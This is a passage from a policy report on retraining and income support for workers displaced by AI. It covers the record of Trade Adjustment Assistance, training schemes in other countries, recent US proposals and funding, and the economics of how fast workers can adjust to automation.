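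In 1974, Congress loosened the eligibility test and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. About 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Later laws also covered workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada, workers who made parts for products that competed with imports and, in 2009, service workers. The 2009 law also extended income support to up to two and a half years for people in training.

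The programme lapsed in 2022 because Congress did not renew it. It now serves only workers who had already qualified, and the second Trump administration has proposed ending it altogether.

TAA missed most of the people it was meant for, even under fairly generous rules. Economists estimate that competition from China cost the United States as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, a rate at which covering 2 million people would have taken 15 years. Fewer than 50,000 workers a year started training. Those who did qualify for TAA often waited months or years between losing their job and getting help. Equitable Growth blames officials and lawmakers for worrying more about helping the wrong people than about leaving out workers who should have been covered.

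Refusals may also have lost the incumbent party votes. The political scientist Yotam Margalit's study of the 2004 presidential election, cited by Equitable Growth, found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where officials had refused a bigger share of workers' applications.

### What TAA did for the workers it reached

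For decades, evaluations of TAA were discouraging. The research firm Mathematica published the best known in 2012. After four years, people in the programme had almost caught up with other unemployed workers in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the pay they lost while training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. It acknowledged that four years may be too short to judge long courses, that the Great Recession may have distorted the results, and that the two groups may have differed in ways the data did not show.

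Benjamin Hyman, who later led the study of AI-exposed workers, found a much better result in 2018. He compared applicants from the same industry whose cases went to more lenient or stricter government investigators. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient investigator approves 80% of applications and a strict one 60%. Workers couldn't choose their investigator, so if the lenient one's applicants later earn $10,000 more on average, the extra approvals are probably the reason. Only one in five of those applicants was approved only because the investigator was lenient, so the average gain per extra approval is $10,000 divided by 0.2, or $50,000.

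Hyman found that workers gave up about $10,000 in pay while training but earned $50,000 more over ten years. They were more likely to change industry and move to places with better job opportunities. The gains faded only in states where training was short.

A gain of $50,000 over ten years is $5,000 a year, about five times the average in the randomised American trials. But approval also gave people income support and, in some cases, help with moving, so the courses may not account for the whole gain. The method measures the effect only on borderline cases, which one investigator would approve and another reject. Workers with a clear case might have gained more or less. Still, Hyman's method deals with selection better than Mathematica's did, and a ten-year follow-up gives long courses time to raise earnings.

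TAA also offered older workers wage insurance. After the 2009 law, workers over 50 could get up to $10,000 towards the gap between their old and new pay. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify with those just too young, whose prospects should otherwise have been similar. Wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, but the effect then faded to zero. Over four years, it raised total earnings by $18,000, and it brought the government more revenue than it cost.

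This is probably because people went back to work sooner. Someone who used to earn $48,000 may turn down a job at $36,000 and keep looking for months. With a $6,000 top-up, the same offer is worth $42,000, so she is more likely to take it before a long gap in her work history puts other employers off. But these results are for people of about 50, and a 30-year-old might do better to spend the time on a course.

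### Why AI job losses would be harder to prove

TAA investigators could check whether imports of a product had risen. Investigators of job losses from AI would have no comparable record.

If the government charged firms for layoffs caused by AI, it would have to determine which layoffs those were. Suppose an insurer dismisses 40 claims clerks in the same year that it installs new software, loses a large client and moves some of its work to a cheaper city. An investigator would have to decide how many of the 40 lost their jobs to AI, and the insurer's own account might not help. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that critics accuse technology firms of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that really correct earlier over-hiring. A charge would give firms a reason to blame something other than AI.

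Other workers would lose out even if their own workplace used no AI. A small insurer might close because a competitor uses software to charge less. A translation agency might lose its clients to a chatbot, and its freelancers would then get less work without being dismissed. Young people who can't get a first job seem to have lost the most so far, but in their case there is no layoff to investigate. Even economists with payroll records for millions of workers can't say how much of young people's loss is due to AI.

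To avoid investigating each case, Equitable Growth suggests listing the occupations most at risk and helping anyone who loses a job in them. It also suggests a legal limit on how long workers wait for a decision. Approval would be quick, but who gets help would depend on which occupations are listed, and exposure scores can't show who will lose their job.

The alternative is to help all displaced workers, whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours this approach. It argues that nobody knows which jobs AI will affect, and rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". Equitable Growth mostly agrees, and adds that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker who loses a job to AI much more help than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* still recommends looking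 into an adjustment programme for automation that could expand if job losses increased.

Helping every displaced worker would cost more per year, but it would save the cost of investigating why jobs were lost and the months that workers spend waiting for the result. A clerk's need for income and training also hardly depends on why her unit closed. Given the record of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the case for helping everyone is stronger than the case for limiting aid by the cause of job loss.

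### How other countries pay for adult study

Several countries offer support to adults in general, without asking why they need new skills. Their schemes differ mainly in who pays and who chooses the course:

| Scheme | Who chooses the course | Who pays | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: personal training account | The worker | Employers, through a levy | Fees |
| Singapore: training credit and allowance | The worker, partly from a restricted list | The government | Fees and part of lost pay |
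| England: lifelong loan entitlement | The student | The student, if later earnings are high enough | Fees and some living costs |
| Sweden: study support for people in mid-career | The worker, if the course improves job prospects | The government | Most of lost pay, up to a ceiling |
| United Kingdom: apprenticeship levy | The employer | Employers with large wage bills | Training costs |

In France, most employees receive €500 a year in a personal training account, up to a total of €5,000. That can pay for a short course, but it doesn't replace a wage. An app introduced in 2019 made the money easy to spend, and people used it for about 2 million courses in 2021. Driving lessons were popular. Fraudsters targeted the accounts, so the government tightened identity checks and banned cold calls about them. By 2023 the number of courses had fallen to about 1.3 million. In 2024 the government introduced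 a charge of about €100 per course, with an exemption for jobseekers. The French accounts show that many people will use training money they control, but few will change occupation with it.

Singapore has moved towards larger sums for training, with more conditions. It first gave citizens aged 25 and over S$500 to spend on a wide range of courses. In 2024, it gave those aged 40 and over another S$4,000, but only for selected courses more closely linked to jobs. Since 2025, people in this older group who take certain full-time courses have also been able to get half their previous average pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for as long as two years. The allowance is too new for anyone to know its long-term effect on earnings.

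England has chosen to lend people the money for retraining. Its Lifelong Learning Entitlement lets people up to the age of 60 borrow the equivalent of four years of tuition fees, and the government planned to launch it for courses starting from January 2027. People who have already used three years of funding for a degree have about one year left. Borrowers repay only when their income passes a threshold, which gives them some protection if the course doesn't lead to a better job. Adults may still be unwilling to borrow. The number of part-time students in England fell by about half between 2010 and 2015, when fees rose sharply, even though many of them could get loans.

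Sweden comes closest to covering the $44,000 in pay that the American clerk would lose. Since 2023, people aged 27 to 62 with a long work history can receive up to 80% of their lost pay, subject to a cap, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. They don't have to lose their jobs first, so someone in a declining occupation can retrain while still employed. Such support is expensive, and Finland abolished a similar allowance for adult students in 2024 to save money.

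A levy can make employers contribute, but the result depends on who controls the money. Since 2017, British employers have paid 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million into accounts that they could at first use only for apprenticeships. In the first full year, the number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 to 376,000, though other rules changed at the same time, so the levy may not have caused the whole fall. An employer that controls the money has little reason to spend it on a clerk it is about to dismiss. In France, training credit belongs to workers, who keep it after losing their jobs.

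In the 1960s, according to Equitable Growth, American unions and employers agreed to set up "automation funds". Managers, union representatives and outside experts ran the funds together. At the meatpacking company Armour, the fund's leaders struggled at first, then learned to combine retraining with relocation help and support from government programmes. The funds did not fully make up for the job losses, but their leaders could change methods much faster than Congress could change TAA. Few American office workers could set one up today, because few belong to a union.

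### What the United States has funded so far

The largest new source of money is private. In June 2026, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, founded RAISE US, a nonprofit to help American workers adapt to AI. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America. Its first programmes are in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

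By late October, commitments to RAISE US had passed $735 million, with new support from Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart, according to Allen (2026) in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*. Its goal is $1 billion over several years. The group plans to expand apprenticeships and training for people early in their careers, retrain people in mid-career, and test ways to support workers that Congress could later adopt. Boak quotes Raimondo as having little hope of "bold action by Congress in the next few years".

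If RAISE US spent all $735 million on courses, it could pay for about 56,500 places at the $13,000 each that training cost in the American trials. That is slightly more than the number of people who started training through TAA each year in the mid-2000s, but RAISE US has to spread its money over several years. It will therefore probably be most useful for testing ideas. The AI companies among its backers benefit if the public accepts their technology, and they may prefer a voluntary fund to a new tax. RAISE US doesn't disclose individual donations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money comes from these companies.

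Federal help aimed at workers displaced by AI is still only a proposal. Workers can use job centres, ordinary unemployment insurance and the new Pell Grants for short courses whatever the cause of their job loss. Brookings describes the many new ideas as "a soup, not a plan", although some states have begun to consider a "right to retraining".

Several of the proposals would insure workers' pay. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* describes and costs a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Brookings' earlier *Wage insurance* (2016) proposed replacing half of lost pay, up to $200 a week. Someone whose pay fell from $800 a week to $400 would get the full $200, for a total of $600. Third Way's *AI disruption plan preparing Americans for the next great labor shock* calls for federal wage insurance for people above a certain age and a national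 minimum for unemployment benefits, which would expand automatically when layoffs rise.

Other proposals combine income support with training. In May 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was working on a bill to support the incomes of people who retrain after losing a job to AI, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, wants unions to run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly because this would bring more workers into contact with unions. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify delay, because some policies can help workers now.

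The AI company Anthropic has published a policy framework with tiers of measures for scenarios ranging from mild disruption to a future in which work no longer provides most people's income. The Job's *Economic Stabilizers* reports that the measures for a less severe rise in unemployment include training grants and wage insurance. Google has endorsed eight bipartisan proposals, including tax credits to encourage training in AI skills.

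### Whether to insure income or pay for training

Supporters of income insurance want to help displaced workers whatever they do next. A clerk who can find a decent job straight away doesn't have to enrol on a course to qualify, and so avoids the lock-in effect. Forcing people to train doesn't work very well. When the government found that many TAA recipients took the payments without training, it tied payments more closely to courses, but many workers still chose not to take part. Some couldn't find a good course, and others didn't think one was worth their time.

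Wage insurance also partly compensates workers for lower pay in their next job, which accounts for most of what experienced American workers lose. But it doesn't last long enough to replace much of that loss. If a worker's pay falls by $12,000 a year and the government covers half the gap for two years, she receives $12,000. The 40-year-old in Jacobson and colleagues' example loses $228,000 over the rest of her career, so the payments would cover about 5% of her loss. When the payments ended, her skills would still be out of date. Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up part of the difference.

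The case for tying aid to training is that a useful skill can keep raising pay after the support ends. Many people don't enrol because they can't go without income while they study, and income support solves that problem while a voucher for fees doesn't. Hyman's results suggest that long training with income support can work for displaced workers, although the average results of American courses are much weaker. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that past programmes did little for workers and raised costs for society, and that such programmes could now leave millions of people idle. The early TAA evaluations support their argument, but Hyman's findings on training and wage insurance don't.

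Whether retraining or wage insurance is the better choice depends largely on the worker's age. A 55-year-old clerk only breaks even on a two-year course, so wage insurance probably suits her better. A 35-year-old has time to recover the cost, but only if she has something to live on while she studies. Equitable Growth similarly concludes that most displaced workers need income support and training together, with wage insurance for older ones.

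The support workers need depends on how much unemployment AI causes and how long it lasts. If unemployment rises only for a short time, *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. If AI causes lasting joblessness on a large scale, the paper argues for a guaranteed income instead, because helping people move to other jobs only works while there are enough jobs.

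Most of these schemes would do little for the young people who have lost most so far. Wage insurance requires a previous wage to compare with the new one, unemployment insurance generally requires a work history, and Sweden's study support requires a long one. A 22-year-old who never got a first job as a claims clerk would qualify for none of them. A subsidised apprenticeship would help her more, because it would give her a wage and the practice that junior jobs used to provide.

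## Whether retraining can match the speed and scale of automation

A government can retrain displaced workers only as fast as colleges can teach them and employers can hire them, no matter how much money it provides. Whether that is fast enough depends on how many people lose their jobs and how quickly.

### How a queue for training builds up

The number of people who can start training each year depends on how many places there are and how long a course lasts:

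$$\text{starts per year} = \text{places} \times \frac{12}{\text{months per course}}$$

A training system with 100,000 places and six-month courses can admit 200,000 people a year, roughly as many as receive WIOA training vouchers. If more than 200,000 people lose their jobs and want to retrain in a year, the rest have to wait.

Suppose automation displaces two million people who want to retrain. If 200,000 of them lose their jobs each year for ten years, nobody has to wait. If 500,000 lose their jobs each year for four years, the queue grows by 300,000 a year. These are the numbers waiting in the faster case, with and without more places:

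| End of year | No new places | Places doubled at the start | Places doubled after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 3 | 900,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| 4 | 1,200,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| 6 | 800,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 7 | 600,000 | 0 | 0 |

If colleges add no places, someone who loses a job at the end of year four waits six years for a course. Doubling the places at the start cuts the wait to one year, but doubling them three years later cuts it only to two and a half years. Colleges would therefore have to expand before most of the layoffs, when nobody knows for certain which jobs will be lost.

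Most people would take a worse job or stop looking for work rather than wait six years, so the actual queue would be shorter than in the table. Not everyone who trains finds matching work. If only 37% did, as under Trade Adjustment Assistance, training all two million people would put 740,000 of them in the occupation they had trained for.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models automation when displaced workers can give up and leave the workforce. Automation eventually displaces 35% of workers in both main simulations, but displacement peaks after about three years in one and 20 years in the other. Each year, about a fifth of the displaced workers who are still searching or training move into a new kind of work. Others leave for good, and more do so when layoffs outpace retraining or when pay in the new jobs falls. After the slow transition, 93.2% of working-age people remain in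 the workforce, compared with 85.3% after the fast one. Pay in the jobs that people retrain for ends up higher after the fast transition, but only because fewer people have moved into them.

The simulations are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model may exaggerate the damage because it leaves out young people entering the workforce and people returning after giving up, and its main version includes no new kinds of work. But it may also understate the effect of limited training places. In the model, the same share of displaced workers retrains successfully each year however many are waiting, even though a college with 100 places can't teach more students when more apply.

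### What it would take to retrain a million people

The United States could afford to train one million displaced workers. At $13,000 each, the average cost in the American trials, the total would be $13 billion, about half of the $25 billion a year that the government spends on Pell Grants. According to *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, about 200,000 people a year receive WIOA vouchers, at a total cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each. The plan would therefore reach five times as many people and cost 26 times as much.

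The results would be modest. If training had the average effect found in the trials, 20,000 to 30,000 more of the million workers would have jobs, and the whole group's combined earnings would rise by about $1 billion a year. If each of the million had lost $12,000 a year in pay, training would make up about a twelfth of the loss.

Jacobs reports that WIOA funds about 75,000 courses from 7,000 providers. A million new trainees would add only about 13 students to each course if they were spread evenly, but trainees don't spread themselves evenly. In past WIOA records, 16% of trainees became lorry drivers. If a million new trainees made the same choices, 160,000 of them would be looking for driving jobs.

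Sector programmes raise pay by much more, but Year Up, Per Scholas and Project QUEST together enrolled only about 5,000 people a year outside their trials. They would have to grow 40-fold to train a million people in five years. Even if they doubled in size every two years, which would be very fast for programmes that depend on employers' trust, they would need more than ten years to reach that scale.

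### Whether trainees take jobs from other people

Most trials can't show whether trainees took jobs that others would have had. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues designed an experiment to measure this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), the French study that Katz and colleagues cite in their work on sector programmes.

In the programme, private agencies helped graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months to look for a job. The researchers sorted 235 local job centres into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible graduates to get help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They could then compare graduates who missed out in areas with the programme to those in areas without it.

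In preliminary results that Crépon and colleagues presented in 2012, unemployed men who were offered help were 5.1 percentage points more likely to find a lasting fixed-term job within six months than men in the same area who weren't. But the men who weren't offered help were 3.9 points less likely to find one than men in areas without the programme. Compared with men in those areas, the men offered help gained only 1.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. An ordinary trial, which compares people only within the same area, would have measured a gain of 5.1 points. The researchers found no similar harm to women who weren't offered help.

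In those early results, the programme created about two jobs for every one it took from somebody else. By the final results, the gains had faded and the programme seemed to have very little net benefit. J-PAL's *job placement and displacement* (2013), a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, adds that the harm to others was greatest where many eligible jobseekers competed for few jobs. Workers would face those conditions in a town where several insurers had closed their claims units.

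If half of the new jobs in the million-person plan would otherwise have gone to other people, the net gain would be 10,000 to 15,000 jobs instead of 20,000 to 30,000. But training may harm other job seekers less than this kind of job search help does if it prepares people for jobs that are hard to fill, such as nursing.

A large number of trainees can also lower pay in the field they enter. In Levy Yeyati's model, pay depends on the number of workers as follows:

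$$\text{new pay} = \text{old pay} \times \left(\frac{\text{old number of workers}}{\text{new number of workers}}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how readily employers take on more people when pay falls, and its plausible range in the model is 1.5 to 4. If retraining adds 10% to the workers in a field, pay falls by between 2% and 6%. For someone on $36,000, that is about $800 to $2,200 a year, which could cancel the average $1,000 gain from training. People who already worked in the field would lose as much. The formula describes the whole economy and assumes that demand for the work doesn't grow, so it gives only a rough estimate for one occupation.

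A programme's past results may be a poor guide once the job market changes. In *Forecasting performance of workforce reskilling programmes*, Hurwitz and Čevora (2021) tried to predict the share of people British programmes would get into work. Their typical error was 3.9% when they used local employment and unemployment, and 6.0% when they used the average of past results. The idea is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak because they had only 14 yearly results and wrote the paper for a consultancy that might sell such forecasts.

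### How workforces have adjusted before

When new technology has required very different skills, the workforce has adjusted mostly through young people choosing different occupations. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, used census records of American men to compare the spread of electricity and assembly lines in factories after 1900 with that of information technology after 1980. For each period, they tested whether occupations more exposed to the new technology grew faster.

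After 1900, employment in factory occupations grew quickly, and older men moved into them too. The increase was only 21% larger among men under 30 than among men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, pay in the occupations that benefited most from information technology rose within ten years, but their share of employment didn't rise until after 2000. Nearly all of that growth came from younger men, and older men hardly moved into these occupations over the 40 years, despite the higher pay.

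The researchers attribute the difference to how much the new jobs differed from the work people already did. Factory jobs in 1900 involved tasks similar to those in many other jobs, while the jobs that gained from computers involved very different ones. Slow adoption of computers can't explain the delay, because employers raised pay early, which they wouldn't have done unless they wanted more of these workers. The task comparison for 1900 is rough, though, because it relies on much later descriptions of what people in each occupation did.

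The study shows who moved into growing occupations, not what happened to people who lost their jobs. It also doesn't prove that older workers couldn't have learned the new work. Many may have lacked the time or money to train, and the injured Danish workers who went to college show that experienced adults can retrain with enough support. Adão and colleagues estimate that making existing workers much more willing or able to move would remove about a third of the loss from slow adjustment. In their example, a 1% rise in relative pay in the growing jobs raises the relative number of existing workers in them by 3%, rather than leaving it unchanged.

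An earlier version of the study, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, argues that judging a new technology by its first years makes its long-run effects look worse than they are. The gains grow as new generations enter the workforce with suitable skills, but this does little to help older workers.

### If the change takes years instead of decades

One insurer can shrink quickly without layoffs because some of its clerks leave for other insurers. If every insurer is shrinking, the occupation can lose workers only when they retire, stop working or move to other kinds of work.

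Suppose there are 100 claims clerks, spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and software makes 40 of them unnecessary. About 2.5 clerks retire each year. If the jobs disappear over 16 years, retirements cover the whole reduction, and only the young people who would have replaced the retired clerks have to choose another occupation. If the jobs disappear over five years, retirements cover about 12 of them, and the other 28 clerks have to find different work. Faster automation therefore shifts much of the adjustment from people who haven't yet chosen an occupation to people who have worked in one for years.

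Young people's usual route into a job may also work less well if AI takes over junior tasks, a risk that Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) study. A college can train a 20-year-old for something other than claims handling, but she still needs an employer who will hire a beginner.

Older workforces would find it harder to adjust to fast automation. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes that displaced older workers complete retraining at 60% of the rate of younger ones and are more likely to give up. Under these assumptions, the best speed of automation is about a third lower when 35% of displaced workers are young than when 75% are. OECD figures cited in the paper support the general idea, since only a third of people aged 60 to 65 take part in training, compared with more than half of those aged 25 to 44.

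According to the paper, young people may lose more jobs to AI at first, but they can more easily train for other work, so older workers could still make up most of those who never return to work.

### Training for a job that AI may change next

Workers can also retrain for jobs that are later automated. According to Jacobs, the large federal programme of the 1960s typically trained men as machine shop workers, car mechanics and welders, and women for clerical and administrative jobs. Computers later took over much of that clerical work. A woman who trained as a typist in 1965 could still use the skill for many years, but someone who trains for office work now may have less time before the work is automated.

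The risk can be estimated for the 35-year-old claims clerk who was choosing between a 12-week course and a two-year one. Suppose the costs and raises are the same as before, but there is a fixed chance each year, starting when she enrols, that AI will permanently wipe out the extra pay. Her average net gain, with future earnings discounted at 3%, is:

| Yearly chance that the gain ends | 12-week course | Two-year course |
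|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$14,000 | +$83,000 |
| 5% | +$4,000 | +$18,000 |
| 10% | −$500 | −$11,000 |

A 5% yearly risk removes more than three quarters of the benefit of the long course, and a 10% risk makes both courses a bad investment. But the table assumes the $34,000 job she could take without training is safe. If AI is likely to end that job too, moving to a safer occupation is worth more than the table shows.

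Workers in declining occupations can move most easily into similar roles, but those moves may also be the riskiest, because employers expect many of these roles to decline too. Brookings recommends skilled nursing and the building trades, which are short of staff and less vulnerable to AI, but doesn't consider them "future-proof". Both are very different from an office clerk's work, and nursing takes years to learn. Moving to a safer occupation can therefore mean a longer course and more pay lost during training.

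Better forecasts would reduce the risk. Jacobs suggests that AI companies help governments predict which jobs will shrink or grow, using tests of what the latest models can do, records of how people use them, online job adverts and surveys of employers. AI companies know earlier than colleges what their next models can do. But they could still misjudge how quickly employers will use those models, and they may not want to announce which jobs their products could replace.

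### Whether AI tutors could shorten training

AI may also help people learn faster. An AI tutor that is available at any hour, adapts to each student and repeats explanations as often as needed could be especially useful to a parent who studies after the children are in bed. It could also reach people who live far from a college. Jacobs reports that almost 80% of WIOA training takes place entirely in person and only 7% entirely online.

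If AI halved the length of a six-month course, the same 100,000 places could take 400,000 people a year instead of 200,000. In the queue example, that would have the same effect as doubling the number of places, without any new classrooms. Each trainee would save proportionally less time, because a faster course doesn't shorten the search for work. Someone who now needs six months to learn and six to find work would still need nine months in total.

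Some training can't be shortened even if students learn faster. A student nurse has to practise on real patients under supervision, and licensing rules often require a minimum number of hours. If a college used AI to cut an eight-week course to five weeks, the course would be too short to qualify for the new Pell Grants.

There is still little evidence that AI tutors shorten vocational training for adults. *Opportunities and drawbacks of using artificial intelligence for training* suggests that AI could match courses better to employers' needs, but lists the lack of scientific evidence on AI's benefits and cost-effectiveness as an obstacle. There doesn't yet seem to be a randomised trial that tracked displaced adults' earnings after they learned a new occupation with an AI tutor.

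The closest evidence is mixed. AI assistants have helped beginners in customer service work better, but programmers who relied on AI to learn new coding tools were worse at fixing code on their own. An AI tutor that asks questions instead of giving the answer might teach programmers better than an assistant that writes the code.

Online teaching has disappointed before. Jacobs mentions early online courses that simply copied classroom material, and quotes the education researcher Mary Burns as saying that few innovations have caused as much excitement and disappointment as digital technology. Unlike recorded lectures, AI tutors can respond to each student, so the earlier failures don't show that AI tutoring will fail too. But if AI learns to teach a skill well, it may also be close to doing the work itself, and workers would then be retraining faster for jobs that would be automated sooner.

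### Retraining, slowing automation or steering it

People who want retraining to be the main response to automation assume that employers will still need plenty of workers, but with different skills. The present US job market gives them some support. Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* reports that there are about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and that past fears of mass joblessness were mostly unfounded. Building data centres has also created jobs for engineers and construction workers, who are already scarce. If this continues, a shortage of skills will be a bigger problem than a shortage of jobs, and more training places would help. But the vacancies may not be for good jobs. Research cited by Jacobs found that about 40% of WIOA trainees were preparing for low-wage support roles, such as nursing assistant.

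Sceptics think there may be too few good jobs to retrain for. Jacobs argues that past technologies did not raise overall unemployment but temporarily reduced the number of skilled jobs open to displaced workers. Brookings makes a similar point about the decline of American manufacturing, after which many people trained and went into debt without finding work. Thorbecke (2026), in *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?*, insists that training has to lead to a job.

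AI could also make skills less valuable even where jobs remain. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) warns that AI and robots could make human expertise much less valuable, certainly in some fields and perhaps more widely. If that happened across the economy, training would mostly decide who got the remaining good jobs. Brookings therefore discusses larger changes, such as a shorter working week and public funds that share the wealth from AI. But unemployment is still low, so the sceptics' case depends on AI doing something that earlier technologies didn't.

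A third group wants to slow automation down. They assume that workers can find other jobs if they have enough time. In the queue example, spreading the same layoffs over ten years instead of four removes the queue without adding any training places. Adão and colleagues cite Beraja and Zorzi, who show that the best government policy depends on how quickly the economy adjusts.

In Levy Yeyati's main model, displacement peaks after about eight years at the best speed of automation, and after about three at the speed used to illustrate what firms might choose on their own. Firms move too fast because they don't pay for the longer queues they cause or for the people who leave work permanently. The result depends on several assumptions, including that a person who gives up work costs society five times as much each year as an unemployed one. Slower automation doesn't replace training in the model,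 and the best speed is faster for a country that can retrain more people, so the paper recommends building that capacity before layoffs peak.

Brookings calls measures that slow automation "brakes" and gives examples from several states. In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California and other states require a person to make certain sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. Many of these laws exist mainly to protect patients and consumers, and they cover few of the jobs most exposed to AI. Broader brakes would delay cheaper and better services for everyone, and might lead an insurer to move its claims work to another state. The extra time would also achieve little unless colleges and workers used it to prepare.

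Governments could instead try to influence what kind of AI firms build and buy. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. For example, a claims tool could help an ordinary clerk investigate complex fraud instead of settling the claim without her. According to Brookings, the three economists propose to encourage such tools through government purchasing, investment and a tax system that doesn't favour machines over workers. This approach assumes that demand for workers depends partly on what firms and governments choose to do, not only on what AI can do. If it worked, fewer people would need to change occupation, and those who did would have more jobs to choose from. But officials would struggle to tell which products deserve support, because an insurer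 can buy software to help its clerks and use the next version to replace them.
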